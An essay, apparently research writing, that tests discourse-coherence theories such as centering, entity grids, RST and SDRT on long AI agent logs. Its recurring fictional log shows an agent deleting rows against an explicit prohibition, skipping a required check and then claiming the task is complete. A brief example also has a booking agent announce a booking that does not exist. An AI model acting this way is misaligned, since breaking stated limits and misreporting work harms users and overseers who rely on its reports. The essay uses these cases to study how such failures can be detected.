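# Measuring the long-range coherence of language model outputs with theories of discourse

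## What does it mean to call a long model output coherent?

In linguistics, a text is coherent if its statements connect into a whole. *Discourse Coherence*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), uses "coherence" to mean whatever distinguishes a real discourse from a set of sentences picked at random from different texts. A discourse here is any connected stretch of language longer than a sentence, such as a news article, a conversation or a novel. Linguists have studied coherence since at least the 1970s, and several of their theories are precise enough for a person to apply by hand and for a program to attempt.

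People who build and test AI systems also talk about coherence, but they usually worry about failures in very long documents or in tasks that take hours or days. Page ninety may contradict page three, or the final work may no longer serve the original request. Whether the linguists' theories help with these failures is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary.

### Models, agents and their logs

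A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Long tasks can exceed it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages, and in most of its experiments the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step.

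An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. In the simplest design, the program runs a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a web search or a database command. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The agent log is the ordered record of messages, actions and tool results. Researchers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses all three words as synonyms.

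Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same entity. *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a sentence about a bank executive in which "Victoria Chen", "her" and "the 38-year-old" all refer to the same person. A program that misses this will count her as several people, and any later analysis it does of who the text is about will be wrong.

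A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that grades or labels text, for instance by checking an agent log against a list of criteria. Anthropic recommends LLM judges for open-ended work, where there is no exact answer to compare against, but warns that their results can vary from run to run and that they need calibration against human experts.

The F1 score measures how well a program finds things. Suppose a text contains 16 pairs of coreferring expressions, and a program reports 10 pairs, of which 8 are right. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and its recall is 8/16, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a program can't score high just by reporting every possible pair. Some papers give F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

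### Four properties with one name

In linguistics, a text has discourse coherence when its statements connect through shared entities, through relations such as cause or contrast, and through common purposes. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate its absence with a pair of sentences from a 1979 paper by Jerry Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Readers cannot see why the second sentence follows the first, and they tend to invent reasons, such as a spinach shortage in France. A second sentence about John having to attend a conference would give a reason for the trip. Linguists call this kind of connection between neighbouring sentences local coherence. Global coherence is a property of the whole text. A persuasive essay has it when its premises bear on the claim it is meant to defend.

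Consistency is the absence of contradiction, either between parts of an output or between the output and its instructions. The spinach passage is consistent, since a train passenger may like spinach. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a study of whether language models recognise incoherence in stories, has the opposite case in its title. A story might say that Mary is a strict vegetarian, comes home hungry and therefore eats a cheeseburger. These statements are connected, because they share a person and one gives the cause of another, but they contradict each other. The study's subtitle calls this sort of fault "incoherence", but it is a failure of consistency rather than connection.

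Backlund and Petersson use "long-term coherence" differently, to mean the ability to do tasks over long time horizons. An agent has this long-horizon coherence when its actions stay directed at its task over many steps. Good prose does not guarantee it, because an agent that departs over time from the goal in its instructions, which researchers call goal drift, may still describe every step in well-connected sentences. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent might end its log by announcing that the flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. That log can be connected and free of internal contradiction even though the job is not done. Conversely, an agent might move a database correctly but leave a log that is poor by both textual standards, with a string of terse commands and two remarks that disagree about the number of rows.

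The remaining use of the word concerns repeated attempts at the same task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all thirty times someone asks for the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of zero on that question. By contrast, an agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four may leave a log with no mistakes each time it succeeds, but its chance of succeeding three times in a row is only 0.75³, or about 42%. Reading a single log can't reveal this inconsistency, because it is a property of the whole set of attempts.

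A finding about one of these properties is therefore not a finding about another, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *Which course?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that models with impressive surface fluency often struggle with global consistency, logical flow and discourse-level planning. This claim covers at least two of the four properties, and it is part of an argument for a new undergraduate course, which did not require measuring them separately. The claim may well be right, but it does not establish which of the faults are common or whether they occur together.

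### Cohesion

The distinction between coherence and cohesion also matters for measurement, because cohesion is much easier to count. Cohesion is the set of surface links in a text: pronouns, repeated words, connectives such as "although" and "then", and the definite article in "the device" when an earlier sentence has introduced a device. *From clause to text* (Stefanowitsch, 2020) treats coherence as a matter of content and cohesion as a matter of form. Bill Mann, who helped create one of the main theories of discourse, similarly describes cohesion as links from one part of a text to another and coherence as an impression of wholeness (*Coherence*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, 1999).

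Stefanowitsch uses three altered versions of an encyclopedia entry on apple corers to separate coherence from the pronouns and connectives that link sentences. The first version removes these linking words so that every sentence could stand alone, and it is clumsy but still makes sense as a whole. The second keeps them but shuffles the clauses, and it is no longer coherent, although the topic and the information are the same. The third keeps all the linking words but fills the space between them with phrases from unrelated texts. It describes an "it" which, when someone pushes it into a wooden board, "removes the distress of jealousy and failure". Readers still search for what "it" refers to, because the linking words lead them to assume a connection even where they cannot find one.

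Ordinary talk can be coherent without being cohesive. *An ELT Glossary* (2012), a reference site for language teachers, repeats linguist Henry Widdowson's well-known example, in which one person says that the phone is ringing and the other replies "I'm in the bath!" The reply is easy to understand even though no word in it links back to the phone. This is rare in longer texts. Mann thought that coherent texts without any of the familiar cohesive devices could be constructed but were extremely hard to find.

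Counting surface links is a reasonable way to estimate coherence in human writing. It is less clear that this works for language models, which produce connectives and pronouns fluently whether or not the content is coherent. Models may also misjudge coherence when they read. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studies words such as "again", which tie a statement to something earlier in the text. It gave ten models with exposure to Dutch the materials from three psycholinguistic experiments and found evidence of "coherence illusions", in which a misleading context makes a faulty passage look connected. An LLM judge might be open to the same illusion when reading long logs, but that would need its own test, since the study used short Dutch passages.

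Some linguists doubt that coherence is in the text at all. The main theme of *Coherence in Spontaneous Text* (Gernsbacher and Givón, 1995) is that coherence is a mental phenomenon that emerges as people produce and understand language. Teun van Dijk gives a famous example: "We will have guests for lunch. Calderon was a great Spanish writer." The two sentences seem unrelated, but they make complete sense to a reader who knows that the guests all admire Calderón. Ulbaek (2016), in *Second Order Coherence*, replies that adding a middle sentence with this fact about the guests makes the passage coherent in the ordinary way.

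For anyone building a measure, the main issue in this dispute is background knowledge. An engineer who runs the servers will see connections between parts of an agent log that the log doesn't state, but a program without that knowledge will miss them and report a gap.

### An example log

The following log is fictional. A real agent's log would have many commands and tool results around sentences like these. U stands for "utterance", the unit that several theories of discourse use.

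- U1: The customer table must move to server B and be checked there, and no row anywhere may be deleted.
- U2: The customer table is now on server B.
- U3: Server B is slow.
- U4: It holds a large log table.
- U5: The log table lost its old rows in a clean-up.
- U6: It is now small, and the task is complete.

A table here is a set of records in a database, and each record is a row. Server B stores its history of events in the log table, which is unrelated to the agent log. The agent log is the list of six utterances, in which U1 gives the instructions and the rest report on the work.

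Each step in the log follows from the last. U2 reports the move that U1 asked for. U3 continues with server B, mentioned at the end of U2, and U4 offers a likely explanation for the slowness. U5 continues with the log table, and U6 gives the result of the clean-up. A quick reader could therefore miss that nobody checked the customer table and that the clean-up deleted rows, even though U1 had ruled out deleting any row anywhere.

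The text reports the deletion that broke the prohibition, but only indirectly, since "lost its old rows" avoids the word "delete" and leaves out who did it. A reader also has to see that "anywhere" in U1 covers the log table, which U1 never mentions. By contrast, no sentence shows that the check was skipped. The omission makes none of the sentences from U2 to U5 false or out of place, and only a reader who remembers U1 can tell that the claim of completion in U6 is wrong. The customer table doesn't come up after U2, and "the task" is the only expression near the end that refers back to the instructions.

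Ulbaek quotes a text with the same structure that van Dijk composed in 1980. John is ill and calls the doctor. The doctor cannot come because his wife wants to go to the theatre. The play is *Othello*, which she thinks they cannot miss because Shakespeare was one of the few dramatists who... Each sentence gives a reason for the one before, and the text drifts away from John's illness. In Ulbaek's terms, it has local coherence but lacks global coherence. A reader probably notices the drift because it is so obvious. The invented log ends with a claim of success, which makes the same drift easier to miss.

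Existing tests would catch some of this. A script that inspects the databases afterwards could find the missing rows if its writer thought to include the log table as well as the customer table. It might find nothing wrong with the customer table, since a table that moved safely looks the same with or without a check. *AutoVend* (2026), reviewing tests of long-running agents, observes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An LLM judge given U1 could plausibly find both faults in six lines, but finding them in six thousand would be harder.

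Discourse theory may not do better. This log would score well on a measure that rewards close ties between neighbouring sentences, for the same reasons that a hurried reader would approve of it. But the theories also deal with larger structures and with the purposes of a text, which might help here because the faults are in how the utterances after U2 relate to U1. Can a theory of discourse detect what went wrong in these six utterances better than existing tests can?

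## How do theories of entities measure coherence?

A coherent text usually keeps returning to the same people and things. Entity-based theories formalize this with rules for tracking discourse entities, which are the people, objects and ideas that a text introduces and can refer to again. The most influential is centering theory. Two later methods, the entity grid and the entity graph, adapt its ideas for computers. All three are simple enough to try by hand on the six utterances about the customer table.

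*Centering*, the 1995 paper by Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi that sets out the theory, compares two short stories about a man called John who wants to buy a piano. In both, he goes excitedly to a music store he has used for years and arrives just as it is closing. John is the subject of every sentence in the first story, while the second alternates between John and the store and is less coherent. Since the content is the same, the difference must come from the wording. They attribute this to the reader's having to work out what each sentence is about, which takes more effort when that keeps changing.

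### Centering theory

Centering assigns three things to each utterance:

- The forward-looking centers (Cf) are the entities that the utterance mentions, ranked by prominence. In English the subject comes first, then objects, then everything else.
- The backward-looking center (Cb) is the entity that links the utterance to the one before. To find it, take the previous utterance's ranked list and pick the highest entity that the current utterance mentions again.
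- The preferred center (Cp) is the highest-ranked entity in the current utterance, and so the best guess at what the next one will be about.

Each utterance after the first should have exactly one backward-looking center (Cb), which can come only from the utterance immediately before. An entity from two utterances back can't be the Cb unless the utterance in between also mentions it.

The theory then labels each step from one utterance to the next. The usual labels come from Brennan, Friedman and Pollard (1987), in *A Centering Approach to Pronouns*, who worked from an early draft of the theory:

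| | Cb is the same as before, or there was none before | Cb has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cb is also the Cp | Continue | Smooth Shift |
| Cb is not the Cp | Retain | Rough Shift |

Continue is the most coherent of these centering transitions, followed by Retain, Smooth Shift and Rough Shift.

Grosz and colleagues have only one kind of shift, which Brennan and colleagues split in two to handle examples like the following. A woman named Brennan drives an Alfa Romeo, and drives too fast. The next sentence is "Friedman races her on weekends." Brennan is still the Cb, but Friedman is now the subject, so this is a Retain. Then comes "She often beats her." On either reading of "she", the Cb is Friedman, because she is the top-ranked entity of the previous sentence. The step is a Smooth Shift if "she" means Friedman, since the Cb is then also the subject, and a Rough Shift if "she" means Brennan.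 The program that Brennan and colleagues built listed 16 possible analyses of the sentence, eliminated 14, and used the ranking of transitions to decide that "she" meant Friedman. They built it to work out what pronouns refer to in an interface for querying databases, not to grade texts.

Under a separate rule, an utterance that uses a pronoun for any entity from the previous utterance must also use one for the Cb. Suppose a passage about John reads, "He called Mike yesterday. John wanted to meet him urgently." The second sentence is odd because it uses a pronoun for Mike but a name for John, whom the passage is about. A reader may even wonder whether there is a second John.

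By 1995, experiments supported the claims that utterances have a single Cb and that speakers prefer a pronoun for it. Grosz and colleagues knew of no such experiments on the ranking of transitions. This is a weakness for measuring coherence, because the ranking is the part of the theory that predicts which texts are more coherent.

### Centering transitions in the example log

In the analysis below, each numbered utterance is one unit. The analysis omits "no row" in U1 because, as Grosz and colleagues note, negated noun phrases typically do not contribute centers.

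| Utterance | Cf, highest-ranked first | Cb | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | customer table, server B | none | |
| U2 | customer table, server B | customer table | Continue |
| U3 | server B | server B | Smooth Shift |
| U4 | server B, log table | server B | Continue |
| U5 | log table, old rows, clean-up | log table | Smooth Shift |
| U6 | log table, task | log table | Continue |

Two of these labels depend on conventions. U1 has no Cb, so strictly U2 has none to continue. Walker, Iida and Cote (1990), in *Centering in Japanese Discourse*, leave the first Cb open so that the second utterance can fill it in, which makes the step a Continue. The last label depends on ranking the earlier of U6's two subjects, "it" and "the task", above the later one. The opposite ranking would make that step a Retain.

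This text is smooth by the theory's standards, because every utterance after U1 has a Cb, there are no Rough Shifts, and the pronouns obey the rule. The two shifts mark where the report moves from the customer table to the server, and then to the log table. But all normal writing changes subject, and Grosz and colleagues regard a shift followed by continuations as typical of coherent text.

The theory misses the failure for two reasons. The first is that it deals with entities and ignores what the text claims about them. If U5 said that the log table *kept* its old rows, every entity, role and transition would be the same, although the agent would have obeyed the prohibition instead of breaking it. Replacing "complete" with "incomplete" in U6 would also leave them all unchanged.

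The other reason is that centering compares only adjacent utterances, so by U4 it no longer takes the instructions into account. Suppose the agent had done the check, and U6 instead read "The customer table passed its checks, and the task is complete." This would be a better report, since it records that a required step took place. But U6 would then share no entity with U5 and so have no Cb, and centering would rate the more informative log as less coherent.

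Grosz and colleagues offer the theory as an account of local coherence only, so none of this refutes it. They leave global coherence to a companion theory of discourse purposes.

### Logs in the first person

Agents often report their own actions, which creates a different problem, as in this rewritten version of U2 to U6: "I moved the customer table to server B. I noticed that server B is slow. I found a large log table on it. I deleted the old rows from the log table. I finished the task."

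If "I" counts as an entity, the agent is the subject of every sentence. The first two transitions are a Retain and a Smooth Shift, because U1 doesn't mention the agent, and the rest are Continues. (If U1 had addressed the agent as "you", all five would be Continues.) The agent could write a thousand sentences about anything, and the score would stay nearly perfect as long as each sentence began with "I".

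When "I" is left out of the analysis, the same five sentences instead give a Continue, a Smooth Shift, a Retain, a Rough Shift and finally an utterance with no Cb. This result looks more like a warning of incoherence mostly because of the grammar of first-person reports, where the things the agent works on are usually grammatical objects. The 1995 paper doesn't settle which analysis is right. A footnote sets aside the complications of deictic pronouns, which are words such as "I" whose reference depends on the situation of speaking.

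### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, kept the idea that coherent texts mention entities in regular patterns, but had a program learn the patterns from data. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. An entity with several roles in one sentence gets the highest. For the original log, the grid looks like this:

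| | customer table | server B | log table | old rows | clean-up | task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | S | X | – | – | – | – |
| U2 | S | X | – | – | – | – |
| U3 | – | S | – | – | – | – |
| U4 | – | S | O | – | – | – |
| U5 | – | – | S | O | X | – |
| U6 | – | – | S | – | – | S |

A transition in the grid is a step down a single column, unlike a centering transition, which concerns a whole utterance. Six columns with five steps each give 30 transitions. The transition [S S], where an entity is the subject of two consecutive sentences, occurs three times, so its probability is 3/30, or 0.10. The transition [S –], where the subject of one sentence is absent from the next, occurs twice, for a probability of 2/30, or about 0.07. For comparison, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce Barzilay and Lapata's grid for a six-sentence news text about Microsoft's antitrust trial, in which [S –] has a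 probability of 6/75, or 0.08.

Each cell has one of four values, so there are 16 possible transitions between two sentences. The probabilities of these transitions form a list of 16 numbers that describes the text. A learning program can compare the lists for more and less coherent texts to find which probabilities are associated with coherence.

The drift is fairly easy to see in the grid. The customer table appears only in the top left corner, server B is then the main entity until U4, and the log table is the main entity after that. In the Microsoft text, the company appears in five of the six sentences. The probabilities lose most of this information because they pool the columns and ignore where in the text each step occurs. Barzilay and Lapata also limited transitions to at most three sentences to keep the computation manageable. The disappearance of the customer table becomes one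 [S –] and three cases of [– –], which is the most common transition in the log, with 16 of the 30.

### The entity graph

A graph can connect sentences that are far apart. *Graph-based Local Coherence Modeling* (Guinaudeau and Strube, 2013) treats each sentence as a node and draws a link from an earlier sentence to a later one whenever they share an entity. The coherence score is the average outdegree, which is the total weight of the links divided by the number of sentences, and computing it requires no training.

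In the simplest version, every link has a weight of 1. The example log has nine links. U1, U2, U3 and U4 all share server B, so each links to every later one in that group, which gives six links. U1 and U2 also share the customer table, but this doesn't add another link. U4, U5 and U6 share the log table, which gives three more links. The score is 9/6, or 1.5.

No link directly connects U1, U2 or U3 to U5 or U6. The two halves of the log are connected only through U4, which mentions both the server and the log table. So the utterance that claims success has no direct link to the one that defined the task. This is the first sign of a problem that any of the entity methods has detected.

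However, averaging can hide it. Guinaudeau and Strube describe several ways to weight the links between sentences. One uses grammatical roles, with 3 for a subject, 2 for an object and 1 for anything else. For each entity that two sentences share, the program multiplies the entity's weights in those sentences, then adds up the products to get the weight of the link. Any version can also divide each link's weight by the distance between the sentences, so that distant links count for less. The table compares the original log with the version whose last line records that the customer table passed its checks.

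| Weighting of links | Original U6 | U6 that reports the check |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| All equal, divided by distance | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| By grammatical role | 8.67 | 9.17 |
| By grammatical role, divided by distance | 7.33 | 6.01 |

The better ending scores higher only with grammatical weights and no penalty for distance. With the penalty, the log that drifted off topic again scores higher, because a link back to the instructions spans a long distance and so adds little to the score.

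Their experiments gave mixed evidence on whether to apply the penalty. It was essential for telling 61 documents, mostly news, from shuffled copies. The best version of the graph was right 88.9% of the time on this task, compared with 87.7% for the basic entity grid and 91.5% for an extended grid. But the penalty generally made the graph worse or no better at judging which of two summaries people had found more coherent. A harder test was to put a single missing sentence back in its place, and the best accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A failed log may resemble this test, since most of its sentences can be in the right place. In *A Neural Graph-based Local Coherence Model*, Mesgar, Ribeiro and Gurevych later replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the graph.

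The links in an entity grid also depend on what counts as the same entity. Guinaudeau and Strube mention an extension of the grid that joins phrases with the same main noun. Assuming that it ignores plurals, this would connect "row" in U1 with "rows" in U5. A reviewer most needs to read these two utterances together, because U1 contains the prohibition and U5 its violation. But the extension would also merge the customer table with the log table, because both phrases have the main noun "table". And the link between U1 and U5 would still be there if the rows had survived, so someone would have to read both utterances to find out whether they had.

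### Fit with real texts

Centering theory does not fully define several of its terms. In *Centering*, Poesio, Stevenson and colleagues (2004) treat them as settings that a researcher has to choose. These settings include what counts as an utterance, which utterance is the previous one, how to rank entities, and whether an utterance "realizes" an entity that it only implies. For example, a mention of a door may imply the house from the sentence before.

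Ranking varies by language. For Japanese, Walker and colleagues rank the topic first, which Japanese marks with a particle, then the person whose point of view the speaker adopts, and then the subject. The size of an utterance matters just as much. In the example log, if "no row anywhere may be deleted" and "the task is complete" become utterances of their own, they have no Cb, and neither does U2, which now follows the prohibition instead of the sentence about the customer table. The log then has three breaks instead of none. Two of them are at the prohibition and the claim of success, but an honest claim of success in the same place would cause the same break.

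Poesio and colleagues annotated English texts from several genres and tested many combinations of settings. The pronoun rule held under most of them, though settings with fewer breaks in coherence had more violations of the rule. The claim that each utterance after the first has exactly one Cb did not hold under the most conventional settings, and 20% to 25% of utterances violated it even under the most favourable ones. If a fifth of the utterances in ordinary texts violate this central claim, a missing Cb in an agent log is weak evidence of a problem.

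Another way to test centering is to check whether it scores a document's original sentence order above shuffled versions. Nikiforos Karamanis and colleagues studied this in 2004 and 2009, and Jiang, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Investigating the Role of Centering Theory in the Context of Neural Coreference*, applied the 2004 method to a much larger collection. They shuffled each document many times and gave a centering measure one point whenever the original scored better than a shuffled copy and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score about 50%. With human annotations of coreference, six centering measures scored between 77% and 84%.

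So centering captures something real about how people order their sentences, but it needs good coreference to do so. When Jiang and colleagues used a barely trained coreference program, with an F1 score of 17.5 out of 100, most of the measures fell to about 46%. Shuffling is also a crude way to make a text incoherent. The utterances in the example log are already in a natural order, and the problem is how the log relates to the task.

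In a long log, the entities that stand out in individual utterances may not be the ones that matter in the whole document. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, studied this in 24 genres of English, from courtroom transcripts to travel guides. They collected five summaries of each document and measured an entity's importance by how many of the summaries mentioned it. Ignoring signs, importance correlated at 0.35 with an entity's average rank within its utterances and at only 0.12 with the average quality of the centering transitions around it. It correlated more strongly with the number of mentions, at 0.45, and most strongly with how widely they were spread across the document, at 0.54.

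The share of mentions in which an entity was the Cb also did well, at 0.52, but it added nothing significant once the number of mentions was known. Some centering features remained useful in the combined models, particularly the best transition in which an entity took part. An entity's prominence in single utterances therefore carries over to the whole document to some extent, but its repetition and spread are more informative.

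Even these stronger measures would misidentify the main topic of the example log. They would choose server B because it appears in four of the six utterances, while the customer table appears in only two, both at the start. But to the person who wrote U1, the server is only the place where the table should go. The table matters because of the request, however rarely the agent mentions it.

Poesio and colleagues conclude that a theory of entities needs to be combined with at least a theory of relations between statements. An example from Jiang and colleagues shows why: Mitt flew to San Diego for the weekend, and Rick stayed in Kansas to campaign. The two statements share no entity, so they have no link under centering, but a reader immediately sees that they describe what two politicians were doing at the same time.

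## How do theories of rhetorical relations measure coherence?

Readers can connect the sentences about Mitt and Rick because the two men's weekends contrast. Contrast is a rhetorical relation, a labelled link between pieces of text, as are cause and elaboration. Several theories use these relations to explain coherence. They differ on whether the relations in a text form a single tree, a looser network or no larger structure, and this affects which faults each theory could reveal in an agent log.

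### Rhetorical Structure Theory

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) came out of an attempt to make a computer write. Around 1983, Bill Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen found that no existing theory of discourse was detailed enough to base a program on, so they studied carefully edited texts and developed their own. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) gave the theory its standard definitions.

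An analyst first cuts the text into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses. The analyst then joins neighbouring units with a relation, and repeats this with the resulting spans until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations, one part is the nucleus, which is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other is a satellite that supports it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside." The first sentence is the nucleus, and the second is a satellite that gives evidence for it. A few relations, such as Contrast and Sequence, join parts of equal weight.

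Each relation has a definition that a person can check. For Evidence, the RST site's *Relation Definitions* has these conditions:

- The reader might not believe the nucleus as much as the writer would like.
- The reader believes the satellite, or will find it credible.
- Understanding the satellite makes the reader believe the nucleus more, and the writer intends this effect.

Every condition implicitly begins with "It is plausible to the analyst that it was plausible to the author that". So the analyst only has to judge whether the writer plausibly offered a parked car as evidence that Kevin is here, not whether the car really shows that he is.

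### A tree for the example log

Two utterances in the log about the customer table contain more than one clause. U1 splits into the move (1a), the check (1b) and the ban on deleting rows (1c), while U6 splits into "It is now small" (6a) and "the task is complete" (6b). This gives nine units, which the following eight relations join into one tree.

| Spans joined | Relation | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
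| 1a (move) and 1b (check) | Sequence | both |
| 1a–1b and 1c (no deletions) | Conjunction | both |
| U3 (server slow) and U4 (large log table) | Non-volitional Cause | U3 |
| U5 (old rows lost) and 6a (now small) | Non-volitional Result | U5 |
| U3–U4 and U5–6a | Solutionhood | U5–6a |
| U2 (table moved) and U3–6a | Sequence | both |
| U2–6a and 6b (task complete) | Evidence | 6b |
| U1 and U2–6b | Solutionhood | U2–6b |

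"Non-volitional" means that the effect was not a deliberate action. In Solutionhood, the satellite presents a problem or request and the nucleus meets it. This relation appears twice because the clean-up solves the problem of the slow server, and the whole report responds to the instructions.

Another analyst might choose some different labels, but the tree is complete, and every unit has a believable role. Nothing in the tree shows that the check is missing. If the agent had done the check and reported it, the report would have been another step in the Sequence after U2, and the tree would also have been complete, with ten units instead of nine.

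The theory's creators accepted this limit. The RST site's *Intro to RST* describes coherence as the absence of non-sequiturs and gaps, but says that RST concentrates on giving every part of the text an evident role, and the missing check is a gap. The same page defines Solutionhood loosely enough to cover "full or partial satisfaction" of a need, so the relation at the top of the tree holds even though the agent carried out only the first of its three instructions.

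A complete tree is weak evidence of coherence, because RST has a relation called Joint that has no conditions. An analyst who can't find a role for a unit can always attach it with Joint, so even van Dijk's drifting story about John's doctor would get a complete tree.

The tree can even make the failure harder to see. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that a summary might drop the satellites, since nuclei tend to hold the more important information. Dropping the satellites at every level of this tree leaves only 6b, "the task is complete", which is the one false statement in the log.

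But the tree does show where the false statement gets its support. In the Evidence relation, everything from U2 to 6a serves as grounds for believing 6b. A reader who remembers U1 will find these grounds poor, because they include no check and mention a loss of rows. The relation still holds under RST, since the agent plausibly meant the report as evidence. A consistency measure could keep the tree but also require that each satellite really support its nucleus. The definition of each relation can be expanded into separate claims, which an LLM judge could assess one by one. In *Intro to RST*, four relations in a five-unit text about Darwin expand into about 16 such claims.

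This would be a new use for the theory. In RST, a text that denies one of its own implied relations becomes incoherent but not contradictory, so an implausible relation is a reason to look for an inconsistency but doesn't prove there is one.

### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a collection of newspaper articles in which annotators labelled relations without building any larger structure. They started from connectives, words such as "because" and "although", and marked the two stretches of text that each one links. Where neighbouring sentences had no connective, the annotators looked for one that would fit. For instance, one article says that a US agency imposed a gradual ban on asbestos, then that almost all remaining uses will be illegal by 1997. An annotator added an implicit "as a result" between the two. The collection has roughly 18,000 relations with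 a written connective and 16,000 with an implicit one. Annotators labelled neighbouring sentences NoRel if they had no relation.

NoRel is the most direct sign of unattached material in any of these frameworks, but annotators would probably not assign it to the example log. "But" fits between U2 and U3, "because" between U3 and U4, "then" between U4 and U5, and "so" between U5 and U6.

PDTB annotators select only the text that a relation needs. For the relation between U1 and U2, they would link "The customer table must move to server B" to U2 and leave out the check and the ban on deletion. A measure could list the parts of the instructions that no later statement relates to, which would include the check.

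Unfortunately, the check would stay on the list even if the agent had done it. PDTB annotators look for implicit relations only between neighbouring sentences, so they would not link U1 to a report of the check that came after U2. To tell a good log from a bad one, a program would have to compare each instruction with the whole log, which goes well beyond PDTB annotation. PDTB's advantage is its simplicity. In *eRST*, Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) observe that leaving out the higher structure makes annotation easier, and that this has allowed researchers to create large PDTB-style collections in several languages.

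### Segmented Discourse Representation Theory

Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides set out Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) in a 2003 book. It connects the units of a text in a graph, so a unit can have several relations at once. In their example "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", the second sentence both continues the story and contrasts with the first. SDRT defines its relations in a formal logic and has no nuclei or satellites.

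The logic matters for consistency because it makes the truth of a text depend on the relations between its sentences as well as the sentences themselves. Another of their examples is "Max fell. John pushed him." Neither sentence mentions a cause, but together they mean that the push came first and made Max fall. A later sentence saying that John pushed Max only after the fall would contradict this relation, but neither sentence on its own. A program that compared sentences one pair at a time could miss the contradiction.

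SDRT also limits where a new statement can attach. According to *Representing Discourse Coherence* (Wolf and Gibson, 2005), Lascarides and Asher proposed in 1991 that a new statement can attach only to the right frontier of the structure so far, which is the latest unit plus any units above it. A subordinating relation, such as Elaboration, places the new statement below an earlier unit, and later statements can still attach to that unit. A coordinating relation, such as Contrast, places the new statement beside the earlier unit, and later statements can no longer attach to that unit.

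In the passage "John cleaned the kitchen. He scrubbed the oven. He washed the floor. It was filthy," the word "it" can refer to the floor, the latest topic, or to the kitchen, since scrubbing the oven and washing the floor are both parts of cleaning it. "It" can't easily refer to the oven, because once the passage moves on to the floor, a later sentence can't easily continue the one about the oven.

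Under this rule, whether "the task" in U6 can refer back to U1 depends on how the report attaches to the instructions. If U2 to 6a elaborate on how the agent carried out U1, then U1 stays above them on the right frontier, and 6b can attach to it directly. But an analyst could instead call U2 the result of U1. Result is usually a coordinating relation, so U2 would remove U1 from the right frontier, and 6b could attach only to something later.

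Even then, "the task" could still refer to U1, because the rule as Wolf and Gibson describe it concerns the attachment of whole statements, and a noun phrase can refer to something further back. The rule therefore allows the right reading but doesn't require it. "The task" could also mean the clean-up, which is nearer and really is complete. If the agent has drifted enough to treat the clean-up as its task, it may even have meant this.

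If "the task" does mean the job in U1, then 6b is true only if the table moved, somebody checked it there, and nobody deleted any rows. But according to U5, the log table lost rows in a clean-up, so U5 and 6b cannot both be true. This is the first analysis in which the fault is a contradiction. U5 contradicts the claim in the log that the agent fulfilled the order in U1, but not U1 itself, because an order can be broken.

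The missing check is different because no statement in the log denies that it happened, and 6b implies that it did. To catch this, a measure would need an additional rule that flags any event that a claim of success implies but the log doesn't record.

Agent logs suit SDRT in one respect, because they mix language with actions. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of Minecraft conversations in which one player gives instructions and another builds. The units in the collection's graphs include both chat messages and the builder's actions, such as placing a block. An agent's command to delete rows could also be a unit, so an analyst would no longer have to work out what the agent meant by "lost".

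The other feature is length. Tomisaki and colleagues note that relations in SDRT collections rarely span more than 15 clauses. Their main parser, a program that finds the relations automatically, considers only the 15 clauses before each new one. In a log of thousands of lines, it would soon be unable to relate new clauses to the original instructions.

### Trees and crossing links

Wolf and Gibson argue that a tree is the wrong structure for discourse. One of their examples has four statements: (1) schools tried to teach the history of science, (2) they also tried to teach logical thinking, (3) they had some success with the first aim, and (4) they had none with the second. Statement 3 gives details about statement 1, and statement 4 about statement 2. These two links cross when drawn as arcs above the text, and a tree cannot contain crossing links.

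To find out how common crossings are, two annotators marked the relations in 135 news texts, and their agreement was high. Only seven texts had no crossings. On average, removing all the crossings from a text meant deleting 12.5% of its links. Longer texts had more crossings, but the longest had only 143 units, which is short for an agent log.

Egg and Redeker (2010), in *How Complex is Discourse Structure?*, reply that many of these links are not rhetorical relations. In the passage about schools, they attribute the link between the first and third statements to the phrase "the first of these aims", which refers back to an earlier statement as a pronoun might. They also reanalysed half of a news article about interest rates, where Wolf and Gibson's annotation had 19 crossings among 27 relations. Removing one implausible link left 11 crossings, and removing five more long-distance links left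 one. Correcting the span of another relation eliminated the last crossing. In the first 14 texts, relations that merely add detail made up 36% of all relations but 69% of those that skipped at least six units.

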